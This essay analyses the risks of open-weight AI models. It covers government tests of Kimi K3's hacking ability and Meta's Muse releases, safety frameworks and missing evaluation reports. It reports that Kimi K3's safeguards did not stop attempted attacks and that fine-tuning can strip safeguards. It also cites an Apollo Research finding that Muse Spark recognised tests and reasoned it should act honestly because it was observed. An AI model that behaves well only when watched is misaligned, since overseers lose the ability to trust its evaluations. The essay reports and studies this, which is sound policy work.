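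In one test, Kimi K3 had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of the previous month, and 28.5 for the best American closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network.

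The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. Kimi K3 also did much worse on a second test, in which models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, where an attacker can run any program on the target, but the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

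These comparisons show what the models can do, which is different from what a criminal can get them to do. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which ordinary users can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. So a criminal may have to choose between a stronger model that might refuse or report the request and a weaker one that will help. The weaker model becomes more attractive to criminals as it improves.

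Open-weight models are quickly getting better at hacking. In its first public analysis of the gap, AISI estimated in summer 2026 that they were four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for earlier models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found Kimi K3 substantially more reliable in long attacks than the open-weight models the company had tested before.

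Moonshot's next model is an example of what a developer can do about this before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot said it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 85.7% for an open rival from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

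This is marginal-risk reasoning in practice. The cuts lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on this test from above that of DeepSeek's model to slightly below it. But the older Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Removing hacking ability is probably harder than removing knowledge of dangerous biology, because a model learns much of what an attacker needs from ordinary programming. The same skill also helps people find flaws in their own software. Moonshot's restraint was worthwhile, but it only slowed the increase in hacking ability, and anyone who wanted the higher-scoring model could use DeepSeek's.

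### Does giving everyone strong hacking tools make systems safer?

Zuckerberg argued in August 2026 that wide access to AI protects against deliberate misuse. If only one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, he wrote, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use it to strengthen and update every system. As a recent example, he said that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident. Open models have advantages for this work, because a company can run one on its own computers without sending confidential code to anyone, and the running costs are lower.

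Deliberate misuse is hard to counter in time because an attacker can use a new model on the day of its release, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and install it on every affected machine. AI can speed up the first two steps considerably, but it helps less when owners never hear about the repair or their devices can't receive one. Many devices were still vulnerable to Heartbleed five years after the fix. Manufacturers had seven months of private warning about Meltdown and Spectre, which is as long as AISI's upper estimate of closed models' lead over open ones.

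That lead is useful to defenders, because they can use the best closed models to look for flaws before open models can find them too. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported AISI's warning that the narrowing gap leaves them less time to prepare. The attacks to prepare for are also changing quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. (AISI measures length by how long a human expert would need.)

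Zuckerberg may be right about the long run. He expects superintelligence to eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure, which would leave attackers far fewer flaws to exploit. But his own proposals suggest that equal access isn't enough until then. He wants AI companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that engineers can repair critical systems before the public gets the finished ones. Giving defenders this head start is sensible, though he wants to avoid any meaningful delay to release. He also asks companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems, but a developer can't see what someone does with a downloaded copy.

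Early government access would mainly protect critical infrastructure. Zuckerberg expects widely available AI to secure the "long tail" of other systems, which includes many small organisations with few or no security staff. These organisations are the least likely to use a model to find and fix weaknesses in their own networks, and they often have the kind of small, weakly defended systems that UK AISI and CAISI judged Kimi K3 able to attack.

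## Has Meta acted as its own argument implies?

Meta has only partly followed its argument. It has resumed releasing open-weight models after a long gap, and it now has written limits on what it will release. But it keeps its best models closed, and it has published full safety reports on closed models while its largest open model still seems to lack such a report.

If outside testers find faults that Meta's staff miss, they help most with Meta's most capable model, where a missed fault could do the most damage. The argument is therefore a reason for Meta to release its leading models, not only older or smaller ones. To check Meta's conclusions, testers also need to know what it tested and what it found. Meta should also say at what point the danger of releasing a model outweighs the help from testers, because a more capable model is also more useful to criminals and Meta can't recall the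 weights.

In its 2024 comments, Meta attached conditions to releasing models, so withholding one dangerous model would not contradict those comments. A policy of withholding every leading model is harder to reconcile with the claim that open models are generally safer.

### Which models has Meta released?

In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, pointed out that Zuckerberg had already allowed for this, saying on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in what AI could do might make it unsafe to release. The 2025 statement therefore shifted his emphasis more than it reversed his position, but the shift was large. His 2024 letter had presented open release as the safer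 path, and a year later he presented it as a source of risk.

Meta then went more than a year without an open release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). During that time it rebuilt its AI work and started a new family of models called Muse:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April | Closed |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | Closed |
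| Muse Glimmer (30 billion parameters) | 10 August | Public, under Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | Closed at release, with no decision on opening them |
| Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | 12 October | Closed |
| Muse Spark Open (816 billion parameters) | 15 October | Public, with limited commercial terms |

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, gave a safety reason for keeping the first Muse Spark closed. He told Bloomberg that the model "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", particularly in biology, as quoted in TelecomLive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy didn’t work*. His reason fits the conditions Meta set in 2024.

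Muse Spark Open trails Meta's best models. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as version 1.2. Meta had released version 1.3, its most capable model at the time, six weeks before it published the 1.2 weights. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had not decided whether to open version 1.3.

Meta released Muse Wonder three days before Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls the two Wonder models the company's most capable, and Meta offers them only through its own services. In Meta's tests, Muse Wonder Full did better on unfamiliar tasks than one would expect from Muse Spark 1.3's results, which Meta attributed to a larger and stronger base model. The open model was therefore at least two steps behind Meta's most capable models when it was released.

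Wang has said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). In 2024, by contrast, Meta published the weights of its flagship model, Llama 3.1 405B.

Outsiders can still learn from the models Meta does release. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on data generated by the closed Muse Spark models, so the small model may share some of their behaviors. Glimmer also fits in under 20 gigabytes of memory, so a researcher with one consumer graphics card can examine it. Muse Spark Open needs two high-end Apple desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes each. But a fault that exists only in Muse Wonder, which has a larger base model, won't show up in either released model.

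In September 2026 Zuckerberg said it was "quite dangerous" that some other labs were training more advanced models and not releasing them. He also admitted that Meta does not open everything it makes, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. The two statements are compatible if "releasing" a model includes selling access to it, as Meta does with Muse Wonder. Similarly, his August essay was mainly about getting AI to many people, which a company can do without publishing weights.

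That falls short of what Meta's argument about scrutiny implies. If faults in closed models stay hidden for longer, as Meta told NTIA, then so do faults in Muse Wonder.

### What can outsiders check?

In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the April 2026 version of its safety policy, Meta promises to publish a timely "preparedness report" for each frontier model it releases, open or closed. The report is meant to describe the risks Meta looked for, its test results, the safeguards it added, its reasons for going ahead, and how much time and access internal and external testers had. Meta may remove trade secrets but promises to explain what it removed, as far as it safely can.

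In one of these promises, Meta says it will update a report promptly if a change in circumstances materially alters its earlier risk assessment. One of its examples is moving a model from closed deployment to open release, which closely fits Muse Spark Open.

Meta reported on its closed models fairly quickly and candidly. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* is more than 150 pages long and appeared in the same month as the model. It rated the chemical and biological risk as probably "high" before safeguards. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* came out with that model in July. In it, Meta could not rule out a high rating before safeguards for either chemical and biological risk or cybersecurity.

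Less information is available for Muse Spark Open. Meta said the model had met the thresholds for release and that the results showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It referred readers to the model card, a document that accompanies the weights, for detailed results, and said a full evaluation report would be "available soon". More than seven weeks later, in early December, Meta did not appear to have published the report.

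The missing report matters because Muse Spark Open succeeds a model that Meta found might have posed a high risk without its safeguards. Meta gave the open version additional safety training, saying that open weights carry their own considerations. Meta did not explain in its announcement what this training consisted of or how well it withstands fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues reported that safeguards added this late are usually easy to undo. Meta may have found a sturdier method, or it may have concluded that version 1.2 is not very dangerous even without safeguards. Outsiders would need the full results to tell which.

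They could also test the model themselves, since they have the weights. No outside safety test of Muse Spark Open seems to have appeared by early December either. Seven weeks is a short time for careful research, and some testers may not have published yet. But UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released its weights, so an early assessment is possible when the developer and testers arrange one.

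Muse Spark was tested by an outside organisation even though Meta had not published its weights. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, examined a version from shortly before the launch. It found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed, and sometimes reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being tested. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test can appear safer in tests than it is.

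Meta has disclosed more about the sources of its training data than about the data itself. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores AI companies on openness, gave Meta credit for describing how it obtained the data for Llama 4. The sources included public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's conversations with Meta's assistant.

### Where does Meta draw the line?

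Meta first put its limits in writing in February 2025. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of a biological weapon, and describes scenarios in which someone could bring them about. It then sorts models into three levels:

- **Critical:** the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the scenarios, and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta stops developing it.
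- **High:** the model gives significant help towards a scenario, but not enough to carry it out. Meta does not release it unless safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Moderate:** the model gives no significant help. Meta can release it with suitable safeguards.

Under the word "uniquely", a model would not count as critical if an attacker could do the same thing with another tool, which is a strict form of marginal-risk reasoning. The test in the April 2026 version is instead whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario. This is more cautious, since a model can help a great deal without being the only means available. Meta also added loss of control, meaning AI that escapes human direction, to the original categories of cybersecurity and of chemical and biological weapons.

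These documents go well beyond what Meta offered in 2024, when it said only that it decided case by case. Meta now rates a model's risk without safeguards, then judges how much risk remains with them in place. This works for a closed model, because Meta runs the filters and can see whether they are working. But once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards, so the remaining risk may be close to the original risk.

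The framework partly allows for this. It treats open release as a separate kind of deployment, and Meta says it designs its tests around how it will deploy a model and how others might enhance the model's abilities. The problem is less serious for Muse Glimmer, because Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* puts the model's chemical and biological risk in the lowest of the three bands. For Muse Spark Open, much depends on whether Meta assumed that someone would remove the safeguards.

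Outside scrutiny has almost no role in these decisions. A model has to pass Meta's own assessment before the public gets the weights, and Meta does not lower a model's risk level because outsiders might find its faults later. That is sensible, since Meta can't recall the weights after release, but it suggests that the company does not rely on scrutiny to make a dangerous model safe enough to release. The framework makes the more modest claim that independent inspection of open models will "improve the state of the art in risk evaluation".

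Under the April framework, two executives, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, decided whether to release a model, while the board had a general duty to oversee compliance. In August Zuckerberg announced that the board's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. He wrote that no one, including himself, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed.

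This is an improvement if the directors use the power. They can question an executive who wants to launch on schedule, and they can see evidence that Meta won't publish. However, Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta is founder-controlled, and he holds enough shareholder votes to replace the directors. The public also can't see how the directors reach a decision. When Meta announced Muse Spark Open two months later, it said the model had met the thresholds but did not mention a board review.

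### Does Meta's self-interest matter?

Meta has never hidden that it expects to gain from open models. In the 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed technology, as it had depended on Apple's phones. He expected outside developers to improve Llama and make it cheaper to run. Nolan also quoted him as saying that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for companies that sell access to closed models.

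That last reason has become weaker because Meta now sells access to its models too, and subscribers to its programming service get Muse Wonder Full. If Meta published that model's weights, other companies could offer it more cheaply. Meta therefore has a commercial reason to keep its newest models for its own services and release the weights of an older one, as it has done.

European law may add a smaller incentive. As Kitson explained, the EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risks. Muse Glimmer, a small model under a standard open-source licence, seems much more likely to qualify for the exemption than Muse Spark Open.

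Mike Masnick, who founded the technology site Techdirt, agrees with Zuckerberg about open models and the danger of concentrated power, but does not trust him to act on either. In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), he argued that Zuckerberg did more than anyone to turn an open web into a closed one, and took legal action against people who tried to build on Facebook. He thinks Zuckerberg recognized the dangers of concentrated power only when Meta fell behind in AI. Meta was already defending open models in 2023, which complicates that timeline. But Masnick's broader suspicion, that Meta supports openness when it helps the company's market position, fits its 2026 releases quite well.

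None of this shows that the argument from scrutiny is wrong. Whether outsiders find important faults, and whether anyone repairs them, does not depend on who makes the argument. Masnick accepts much of the case for openness while distrusting the person who makes it.

Meta's motive matters when people have to take its word for something. Only Meta knows how many outside reports led to safety fixes in Llama, and for now readers have to rely largely on its own account of the safeguards in Muse Spark Open. Because Meta gains from favourable answers, its claims on these points deserve less trust until others can check them. Motive also helps predict what Meta will do next. If it opens models mainly because that suits its business, it may stop when the business changes, even if outside scrutiny is as useful as it said.

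It is hard to tell from the releases alone how much of Meta's caution is about safety, because Wang's worry about biological risk and a wish to protect sales would both lead the company to hold back its strongest model. Meta could make this clearer by publishing the test results that led it to open version 1.2 but not version 1.3 or Muse Wonder.
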